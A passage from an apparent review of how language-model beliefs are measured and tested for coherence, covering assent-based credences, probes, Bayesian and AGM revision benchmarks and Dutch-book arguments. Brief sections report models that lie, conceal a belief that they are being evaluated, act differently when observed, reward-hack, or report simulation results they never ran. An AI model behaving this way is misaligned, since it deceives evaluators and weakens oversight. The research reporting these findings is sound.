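Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether the app is safe (*p*) and, in a separate conversation, whether the app is not safe (not-*p*):

| Question | Assent | Dissent | Evasion | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |
| not-*p* | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |

The two credences add up to 1.125, although the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think a rational believer's assent to not-*p* should match its dissent from *p*, but they deliberately leave this requirement out of the definition of credence so that the formula can give results like this one. If the evaluator had asked only about *p* and treated the remaining 0.25 as the credence in not-*p*, the two would have added up to 1 automatically and she would have missed the fault.

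Evasions are answers such as "As an AI language model, I can't address this." The formula leaves them out because they may have nothing to do with how strongly the model believes *p*. Counting them would lower its credence in both *p* and not-*p*. In the example, the two assent figures add up to only 0.90, so an evaluator who used them as credences would think the model had too little confidence overall, when by the formula it has too much. But a model that assents with a probability of 0.003, dissents with 0.001 and evades the rest of the time also gets a credence of 0.75, so it would be better to report the share of evasions next to the credence.

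Phrases such as "I am certain that *p*" are harder to classify, since someone who uses one is clearly assenting. Hofweber and colleagues leave them out so that they can ask whether the phrase is justified. A model should write "I am certain" only if its credence is very high, and they suggest that this may be a requirement of coherence. If the phrase counted as assent, using it would raise the credence it is supposed to match. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that *p*" as "*p*, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half as assent.

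Listing every way to agree or disagree is laborious, so Hofweber and colleagues also offer an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no". It can be inaccurate. If "yes" made up only 0.40 of the model's 0.60 for assent, and "no" made up all of its 0.20 for dissent, the approximation would give 0.67 instead of 0.75. Requiring the model to answer "yes" or "no" would avoid the lists, but it would also change the text the model is responding to.

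The method is useful because it works the same way for any proposition and gives a graded answer without asking the model to describe its own confidence. An evaluator who can't see the token probabilities can estimate them by asking the question a thousand times and counting how often each reply appears.

It is less clear that the resulting number is a credence. Someone who is 75% confident that it will rain, and has to say yes or no, will probably say yes every time. A model trained to give its best answer might likewise put almost all of its probability on "yes", and the formula would then give it a credence close to 1. Hofweber and colleagues assume that, other things being equal, a higher probability of "yes" goes with a stronger belief. That is plausible, but it only supports ranking beliefs by strength. The laws of probability apply to the numbers themselves, so a sum of 1.125 could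 come from a distorted scale.

#### Wording and insincere answers

The formula gives the model's credence for one form of question, and another form might give a different result. Goldstein describes a failure that Berglund and colleagues found in some older models. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" couldn't answer when asked who the first woman to travel to space was. GPT-4 had this problem much less often than GPT-3, so it may matter little for current models, but smaller effects of wording are harder to rule out. An evaluator could ask each question in ten wordings and report the range. If credences in *p* varied from 0.60 to 0.80 with the wording, a total of 1.125 for *p* and not-*p* would be weak evidence of incoherent beliefs.

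Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails for a model that can lie. Such a model could give "yes" a probability of 0.99 without believing *p*. They call what they measure "revealed belief" and doubt whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces.

#### Written reasoning

The method also needs some adjustment for models that write out a chain of thought. Such a model starts reasoning after the question, so the probability that it immediately answers "yes" may be tiny or reflect only a first impression. If the evaluator instead measures the probability after the chain is finished, the chain is already part of the context. A model that has just written "so the app is safe" will very probably say yes, even if it could easily have reasoned to the opposite conclusion.

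Suppose three quarters of a model's chains conclude that the app is safe, leaving it with a credence of 0.99 by the formula, and the rest conclude that it isn't, leaving it with a credence of 0.01. An evaluator who looks at one chain will find the model nearly certain one way or the other. If she averages over many chains, she will get 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.75. The average seems a better measure of the trained model, while the credence after a particular chain is a better measure of the agent in that conversation, which will act on the conclusion it has just reached. Comparing a credence from before the chain with one from after it would confuse the trained model with that agent.

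### Reading the network's activity

Researchers also look for beliefs in the activity inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend this because engineers can read and change any number in a language model, see how the output changes, and restart the model from exactly the same state. They also argued in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, since models only produced text and made no long-term plans. This argument is weaker now that agents like the one in our example edit files, run commands and plan their work.

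A common tool is a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. Researchers give the model many sentences they know to be true or false, record its internal activity for each one, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe receives only the activity, so using it is rather like inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Once trained, the probe can classify the activity for sentences that researchers have not labelled.

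Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The states should mostly be true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are meant to explain why it performs well.
- **Coherence.** They should be more or less consistent and shouldn't change when someone rewords the sentence. The same measurement should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
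- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding them should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use them, in the way one uses beliefs, to work out what to output.

A probe can classify sentences accurately without tracking truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that did very well on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes were not tracking truth in general. Other properties are harder to separate from truth than the absence of "not". For example, most well-established facts are also easy to verify online, and a probe could be detecting that instead.

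Later researchers have had more success. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes evidence from Marks and Tegmark that sufficiently large models represent true and false statements along a consistent direction in their activity. Bürger and colleagues found two such directions. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede report that there is still no consensus on whether these models have beliefs.

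Coherence is useful to people who design probes because they can check it without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Burns and colleagues (2022) built a method around this idea. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many things besides the model's own beliefs are coherent in this way, such as what most Westerners believe.

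An evaluator who chooses a probe because it gives coherent results can't then use those results to show that the model is coherent. A probe designed to give *p* and not-*p* opposite values might do so even if the model didn't treat them as opposites. The evaluator could lessen this problem by choosing the probe for its accuracy and its effects on the model's output, then testing coherence on sentences not used to choose it.

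To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, researchers change the state and see whether the output changes as it should. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper, and an experimenter pushes its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. The test is harder to apply when the model's goals are unknown, because true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one. Goldstein denies that even a successful test would show that the state is a belief, because in his view beliefs produce actions together with desires, and these states produce outputs without desires.

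#### Translating activity into text

Some newer tools produce a description instead of a true-or-false verdict. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns a record of internal activity into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions. In pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which, as the paper puts it, the model "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Neither a stated probability nor the Minimal Assent Connection is likely to detect such a belief.

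But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct the activity while misleading human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Even if "this is a test" is a faithful description of some activity, that activity could belong to a belief, a suspicion or a passing thought.

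The same goes for simpler tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading out the concepts a model uses in the middle of its computation, partly by discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious words. They present this work as preliminary. A list of active concepts also doesn't show which ones the model believes apply. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating on the task. The signal may be very useful for catching cheating, but the title's claim that models "know" is stronger than the signal establishes. The signal could reflect a plan to cheat, or some feature of tasks that are easy to cheat on, rather than a belief that one is cheating.

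Anthropic's researchers also study internal activity when they investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that improving and evaluating tools that monitor internal activity has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An evaluator who reads only the model's chain of thought may therefore miss more of what led to its answer.

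### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think researchers should first observe what a model does in many different situations and use this to decide what to look for inside it, rather than begin with its internal activity. They borrow an example from neuroscience: nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists. Biologists first watched birds fly and then asked what feathers contribute.

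They support this with Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as true for the purpose of acting. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance affects what people do and has to be fairly coherent, so an internal state could meet many of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not be a belief. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" can't detect this difference.

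Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation stays in the context. They then observe what the model writes and which tools it uses.

Their argument is convincing about acceptance, but acceptance differs from belief, and someone can accept *p* for one purpose and not-*p* for another without having contradictory beliefs. Behaviour can also mislead, just as answers to questions can. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models' reports about themselves are often misleading, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. In the tests on Claude Opus 4.6, a tool for reading internal activity revealed the model's unspoken belief that it was in a test.

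An evaluator could combine the approaches to find out whether the coding agent believes that the app's payment page works. She could give it the same evidence in two sessions, one for a demonstration to three colleagues and one for a release to a million customers. If the agent relies on the page in the demonstration but checks it again before the release, it may have accepted that the page works without believing it. But it would also behave this way if its credence that the page works were a steady 0.95 and it thought a 5% risk too high for a million customers. To distinguish these explanations, she would also have to measure its credence in each session and vary the evidence to see whether the credence changes in response.

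## Testing the coherence of beliefs and their revision

In the earlier example, the Minimal Assent Connection gave a model credences of 0.75 that the app is safe and 0.375 that it isn't, which are incoherent because they add up to 1.125. Another model might have coherent credences but change them absurdly when a test fails. An evaluator has to ask related questions to find either fault, and also has to supply new evidence to find the second.

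### Why incoherent credences are a fault

Joyce's theorem implies that some coherent pair of credences is closer to the truth than 0.75 and 0.375, whatever the app is like. One such pair is 0.6875 and 0.3125. The table gives each pair's Brier score, the sum of its squared distances from the truth.

| Credences | If the app is safe | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.375 | 0.25² + 0.375² ≈ 0.203 | 0.75² + 0.625² ≈ 0.953 |
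| 0.6875 and 0.3125 | 0.3125² + 0.3125² ≈ 0.195 | 0.6875² + 0.6875² ≈ 0.945 |

The coherent pair scores about 0.008 lower whether or not the app is safe. If the credence that the app is safe is plotted on one axis and the credence that it isn't on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), which is the truth if the app is safe, to (0, 1), which is the truth if it isn't. The model's pair lies off this line. Subtracting half of the excess 0.125 from each credence gives the nearest point on the line, which by Pythagoras's theorem is closer to both ends than the model's pair is. The score improves by half the square of the excess, so correcting a small excess makes little difference. For credences of 0.61 and 0.40, the improvement is only 0.00005.

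The argument shows that the original pair is faulty, but not which pair should replace it. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.75 that the app is safe, the model should move to 0.75 and 0.25, even though this pair scores worse than the original if the app is unsafe (1.125 against 0.953).

A critic could also question the squaring. If we add up the distances without squaring them, both pairs in the table score 0.625 if the app is safe and 1.375 if it isn't, so the incoherent pair is no worse. The usual reply is that plain distances reward exaggeration, since someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect her best score from announcing 1. This seems a good reason to prefer the Brier score, but the argument still relies on a choice of measure.

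The argument also assumes that the model aims at truth, so Hofweber and colleagues don't apply it to base models. Suppose a base model's probabilities of 0.75 and 0.375 accurately reflect how often people write "yes" after each question. Changing them to 0.6875 and 0.3125 would bring them closer to the truth but make the model worse at predicting text.

### Rules for revising beliefs

Suppose the coding agent has a credence of 0.9 that the app is safe, and then a test fails. The test is somewhat unreliable, since 10% of safe apps fail it and 80% of unsafe ones do. Bayes' rule gives the agent's new credence, where the vertical bar means "given":

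P(safe | fail) = P(fail | safe) × P(safe) / P(fail) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53

The prior is the credence before the evidence, 0.9, and the posterior is the credence after it, 0.53. The likelihoods are the probabilities of the evidence if the app is safe, 0.1, and if it isn't, 0.8. The calculation is simpler with odds. The agent starts at 9 to 1 in favour of safety, and the failure is eight times as likely if the app is unsafe, so the odds fall to 9 to 8.

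By itself, the equation relates only a thinker's credences at one time. Bayesians add the diachronic requirement that someone who learns only that the test failed should adopt 0.53 as her new credence.

The standard theory for outright beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their model and its descendants are still the core of the field. Suppose the agent believes that the tests passed, that the app is safe if they passed, that it is therefore safe, and that its icon is blue. The agent then learns that the tests failed. Four of the AGM rules apply as follows:

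- **Success:** it now believes that the tests failed.
- **Consistency:** its new beliefs don't contradict one another, so it stops believing that the tests passed. (The rule makes an exception for new information that is itself contradictory.)
- **Inclusion:** it adds nothing beyond the new information and what follows from that information together with its old beliefs. It doesn't decide that the payment server is down as well.
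- **Preservation:** it still believes that the icon is blue.

In the classical theory, preservation applies only when new information is compatible with the old beliefs, and it requires keeping all of them. Researchers who test language models also use "preservation" for the broader idea in the example, that beliefs unrelated to the new information should be kept.

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that AGM describes rational revision, so people who break its rules are revising irrationally, not refuting it. This defence only works if the rules are right, and the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists several criticisms of them. One is that AGM doesn't distinguish between beliefs that an agent derived from other beliefs and beliefs that it didn't. For example, an agent might believe that an app is safe only because it thinks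 the tests passed. If it stops believing that the tests passed, AGM doesn't require it to stop believing that the app is safe.

Another criticism is that AGM requires an agent to accept any new information it receives. An agent that refused to believe a user's obvious lie would violate the success rule, even though it would be responding well to its evidence. A tester can avoid this problem by stipulating that the new information is true. The original rules also barely constrain how each revision in a series should depend on earlier ones. Later theorists, including Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, proposed further rules for this.

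### Editing a model and giving it evidence

Developers can change what a model believes by retraining it or by editing its weights directly. Hofweber and colleagues argue that neither is a rational process for the model, because an outside force changes the belief and the model doesn't respond to any reason. It is like changing someone's mind with a pill. The rational requirements on beliefs held at a single time still apply after the change. If an engineer edits an agent to believe that the tests failed, and it still believes that they all passed, its beliefs are inconsistent regardless of how it acquired them.

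They go further and deny that Bayesian updating is yet a requirement on language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from what others tell them. Training a model on comic books exposes it to images, but doesn't put it in perceptual contact with the world.

Giving a model evidence in its context seems different from editing it. When the coding agent reads a test log, its weights stay the same, and any change in its beliefs depends on what the log contains. Reading a user's message also looks a lot like learning from what other people say. To check whether the agent is responding to what the log supports or only to the words "tests failed", the evaluator could give it two logs containing those words, one from the current version of the app and one, clearly dated, from a version the company has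 since replaced. If only the first lowers the agent's credence that the app is safe, Bayesian updating seems a fair standard for the agent in that session. That standard would be harder to apply to the trained model, which keeps nothing from the session.

Two older projects studied changes to the weights. For *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Peter Hase, Hofweber and others trained a new model from scratch on partly artificial text to control how coherent the text was. According to Hofweber and colleagues' summary, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text, but current methods of updating the model fell far short of ideal Bayesian updating. The paper also sets out twelve open problems with editing. One is that new information may fit several possible states of the world, so even the engineer may not know what else to change.

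In the other project, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models called rankers on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which work like "less than" and "greater than". A ranker that believes *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c* should also believe that *a* is less than *c*. The rankers didn't have coherent credences after the first round of training, even though all the training text was consistent. They became more coherent after further training on text they had generated themselves. This self-training also helped them update their other beliefs on new evidence, roughly in line with Bayes' rule.

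Self-training is a borderline case for Hofweber and colleagues' claim. It changes the weights, but the model writes the text that spreads the evidence to its other beliefs, so the change doesn't come entirely from outside the model. The rankers are far simpler than today's language models, so they show what is possible in a neural network, not what current models do.

### Negations and how to measure them

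For *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Li, He and Li asked two models 480 pairs of questions, one about whether a label applies and the other about whether it doesn't. These pairs were based on 100 pairs of sentences, which a model had to label "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and 60 questions about medical research. One model was TypeSafe's Jev, which returns a probability instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from 2026, with its reasoning mode off. The researchers measured Qwen's credences in two ways, from the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and by asking it to state a probability.

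| Model and measurement | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both questions | "No" to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, next-token | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Qwen seems to believe too little when measured by its next-token probabilities, often rejecting both a statement and its negation. It leans slightly towards believing too much when measured by the probabilities it states. A single set of credences can't err in both directions, so some of the incoherence must come from the measurement. The next-token measure is essentially Hofweber and colleagues' yes-no approximation, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

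Negative questions can also be ambiguous. If someone asks "Is the app not safe?", the answer "No" could mean that the app is safe or be the start of "No, it isn't." Li and colleagues therefore asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" They also worried about labels such as "contradiction", because "not a contradiction" is a kind of double negative. But when they left those labels out, Qwen's next-token average rose to 0.385.

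With three possible labels, "not X" means the same as "Y or Z". When the researchers asked about "Y or Z" instead, Qwen's next-token credences were even less coherent, at 0.343. Jev's answers to the two wordings differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its 0.064 for negations, so some of its apparent incoherence may be sensitivity to wording.

Doing well on one test of coherence didn't guarantee doing well on others. Jev's credences for a label and its negation nearly added up to 1, but its credences for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

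### Separating wording from incoherence

The best evidence on current models comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, which tested seven models from 2026 on the law of total probability. In one item, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them is a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and the model sees its past record. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be

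0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked each model for all of these probabilities in separate conversations and compared its direct answer with the one that followed from its other answers. This tested whether the answers were consistent with each other, not whether they were correct.

Some items came in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that …" and "How likely is it that …". Suppose a model's direct answer is 10 percentage points too high in one wording, 8 too low in another and 2 too low in the third. The errors average zero, so the model's answers are unstable but not biased in either direction. If the direct answer is about 10 points too high in all three, the judgements themselves conflict, which Potash calls persistent incoherence.

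The gaps below are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Large gaps count for more in the persistent figure, so it can exceed the average.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
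| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The top two models were coherent to within about two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so asking several times and averaging would help, while Gemini's mostly conflicted whatever the wording. The figures for persistent conflicts are quite uncertain because they rest on only 83 cases. Potash could confidently distinguish four of them from zero (GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku).

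All seven models did very well on straightforward calculations. They did worse when they had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims, and Haiku's average gap on these items reached 0.80. Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent, even when Potash compared different wordings of the same question. Incoherence was also a useful warning sign of error, since every model's answers with large gaps were, on average, at least twice as far from the truth as its answers with very small ones.

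### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much more incoherence across conversations. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B for forecasts in 30 scenarios. In one, a Spider-Man film's chance of getting at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes couldn't coherently be higher than its chance of getting at least 90%. Other scenarios tested whether the probabilities of the possible outcomes added up to 1, and whether the same event got the same probability under two descriptions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models failed more than half the scenarios of almost every type. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, Gemini failed 10% of the scenarios and Gemma failed one of the 30.

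The models' age could explain part of the contrast with Potash's results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024. The tasks also differed. Potash included all the relevant records with each question, so a model could work out the same answer every time. A model predicting how good a film will be has no such information in a fresh conversation and has to form a new view each time. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models lack a persistent common representation, not the ability to apply the rules of probability. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit Goldstein's suggestion that a model may just match its later numbers to its earlier ones.

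The studies also scored incoherence differently. Potash measured its size, whereas Filbry and colleagues counted failures. Counting can make small faults look serious. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), at most 0.21% of the tested pairs of propositions were exactly coherent for every model and subject. But the typical change needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for the meanings of words. An evaluator should report sizes like these, because hardly any system would pass a test that required exact coherence.

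### Updating on evidence

The largest of the older tests of Bayesian updating is by Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one of their examples, a speaker in a conversation about literature is about to name a favourite author, who might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is that the speaker prefers "reading social observers". For each such case, the researchers measured three things:

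1. The prior odds are the model's next-token probability for one name divided by its probability for the other, without the evidence.
2. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence after text that names the first author, divided by its probability after text that names the second.
3. The posterior odds compare the two names again, after the evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should change the logarithm of a model's odds by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 cases, between the change a model made and the change it should have made.

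The researchers tested base models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The correlation coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and it generally rose with size. The coefficient doesn't measure whether the changes were large enough, so a model that always changed its log-odds by half as much as it should would still get a perfect 1. All the models changed their log-odds too little. Even the largest Qwen model's changes were typically about half the right size, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 16 would have multiplied them by only about 4.

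The priors, likelihoods and posteriors came from separate conversations. If each conversation has its own agent, the test compares one agent's prior with another's posterior, and a mismatch doesn't show that either revised its beliefs badly. Measuring the prior and posterior in one conversation would test revision more directly, but the model's first answer might influence its second. The models were also base models, which Hofweber and colleagues consider arational. The coefficient may therefore show how closely a model's predictions of text follow Bayes' rule rather than how rational the model is.

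Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on a more explicit task. They created worlds, each with eight classes of fictional proteins and six possible experiments. The model received a prior, all the relevant probabilities and the results so far, and had to give a posterior for each class and choose the next experiment. In a second task, the model played Twenty Questions about animals, and the researchers checked whether its beliefs followed from its own estimates of how likely each answer was.

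Without reasoning, all five models they tested, including three from 2026, ended up giving the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, the three newer models were almost exactly right about the proteins in the simpler worlds, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent through ten rounds of Twenty Questions. In harder worlds, where calculating the posterior required a computer simulation, models that couldn't run code sometimes reported results of simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct posteriors once it could run Python.

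These results show that models can calculate a posterior when given the numbers. They are weaker evidence about ordinary belief revision, in which the coding agent must estimate for itself how likely an unsafe app is to fail a test.

### Giving up beliefs

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests outright belief with 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information may contradict what a model has already accepted. The seven models tested usually satisfied success and consistency, meaning that they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. However, they often violated inclusion and preservation by changing their beliefs more than they needed to.

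Repeated revision caused two further problems. Suppose someone tells the coding agent that the tests failed and later withdraws the report. A model with what the benchmark's abstract calls belief inertia would keep treating the tests as failed. A model that caused "collateral damage" would also drop beliefs unrelated to the report, such as its belief about the icon's colour.

The models with special training in reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better than ordinary chat models at single revisions, but they got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current models. It doesn't contradict Filbry and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps over ten pieces of evidence, because their tasks never involved withdrawing evidence, and a model that only has to add information can do well without tracking which beliefs depend on which.

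It is sometimes rational to keep a belief after some of the evidence for it is withdrawn. If two independent logs show that the tests passed and one turns out to be fake, the agent still has good reason to believe that they passed. Yet *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that models tend to change their answers after a withdrawal even when the answers remain justified. *Belief Revision* (2024), an earlier study of about 30 models, found that models good at updating often did worse when no update was needed. A test of revision should therefore include some cases where the model should keep its beliefs.

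### Drifting without new evidence

A thinker's credences shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If the coding agent has a credence of 0.6 that the app is safe but can expect to reach 0.8 after thinking a bit longer, it should ask why it isn't at 0.8 already. A Bayesian's credence is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested for the martingale property by having two small models, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and OLMo-3-7B (2025), each answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the context. After each answer, they read off the model's exact probabilities for the next one. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary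 for a martingale but not sufficient.

They found two ways to reduce the drift. One was to ask the question separately a few times beforehand and put those answers in the prompt. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones.

The test may have caused some of the incoherence it measured. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when the researchers just asked the question, but only 50% of the time when they told it to produce a list of repeated answers. With five earlier answers in the prompt, its accuracy returned to 78%, so the odd instruction caused at least part of the drop. The martingale standard is also lenient. A model's own answer is no evidence about the question, so ideally it wouldn't change the model's credences at all, but the standard allows changes that cancel out on average.

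Fine-tuning for stability had mixed effects on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. With five earlier answers in the prompt, the fine-tuned model's average mismatch on the common-sense questions was 0.067, compared with 0.107 for the original model when asked directly. With only one earlier answer, its mismatch on a set of science questions was 0.194, worse than the original's 0.125. The fine-tuning rewards agreement between the model's earlier and later answers, whether or not they are correct, so it can make a false belief as stable as a true one.

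## Testing whether choices fit beliefs and one another

A model can have coherent credences and still act as if it had different ones. If the coding agent gives the app a 90% chance of crashing and releases it anyway, its choice doesn't fit its belief, unless it doesn't mind crashes. Its choices can also clash with one another. For example, it might prefer fixing a bug to hiding it, hiding it to ignoring it, and ignoring it to fixing it.

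Goldstein argues that language models are bound to have faults like these because they answer by producing words that are likely to come next, a task that differs in structure from choosing the best action.

### A sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. Goldstein builds one from the earlier example of a model that splits its probability 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 among three hypotheses about A and B, which can't both be true. The model's most likely answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B".

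Now suppose the model is betting at a casino. In three separate conversations, the casino asks the model for the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100. The first bet pays if A is true, the second if B is true, and the third if either is true. If the model's answers follow the same pattern, it names $30, $40 and $30. The casino then sells it the bets on A and B for a total of $70 and buys the bet on "A or B" from it for $30, which leaves the model down $40 before anyone knows whether A or B is true.

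| What is true | Paid at the start | Model wins on A and B | Model owes on "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$40 | $100 | $100 | −$40 |
| B | −$40 | $100 | $100 | −$40 |
| Neither | −$40 | $0 | $0 | −$40 |

A person who averaged over the three hypotheses would name $21, $25 and $46. She would pay $46 in total for the first two bets and receive $46 for the third, so the casino would gain nothing. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book if and only if it breaks the laws of probability.

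Some philosophers think people may state their best guesses even when those guesses don't fit together, so they might excuse the three answers. Goldstein brings in the casino because this defence covers only what people may say and believe, and doesn't give anyone a reason to pay $40 for nothing.

### A preference cycle

In Goldstein's other example, the model chooses among three actions. It divides its probability among four rankings of them, and Goldstein asks which action it would prefer, one pair at a time.

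| Ranking, best first | Weight | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The most likely answers are A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each ranking is transitive, but the answers form a cycle. Majority votes can also form a cycle when every voter's ranking is transitive.

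Someone could exploit this with a money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement. If the model starts with A, it pays a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again and three dollars less.

Cyclic preferences are faulty even if nobody exploits them, because no utility function can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. This fault is easily confused with being exploitable. EJT notes in a LessWrong post that Savage's theorem, which specifies when someone's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, doesn't mention exploitation. An agent with cyclic preferences might also see where the trades were leading and refuse the last one.

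### What the argument assumes

Goldstein's examples depend on four assumptions: the questions come in separate conversations, the model gives its most likely answer, its probabilities for different answers are consistent given what the answers mean, and it remains uncertain among several hypotheses or rankings.

Goldstein argues that the second assumption matters little, because a model that samples its answers can be exploited whenever it gives some probability to each of two rankings. It might pay to swap B for C in one conversation and pay to swap back in the next. Such a model can be exploited, but sampling makes its faults less regular. With the weights in the table, three sampled answers form a cycle only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). In the casino, sampled prices would average $21, $25 and $46, so a casino that had to decide beforehand which bets to buy and sell would only break even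 on average. A casino that could see all three prices first would still gain about $20 a round on average.

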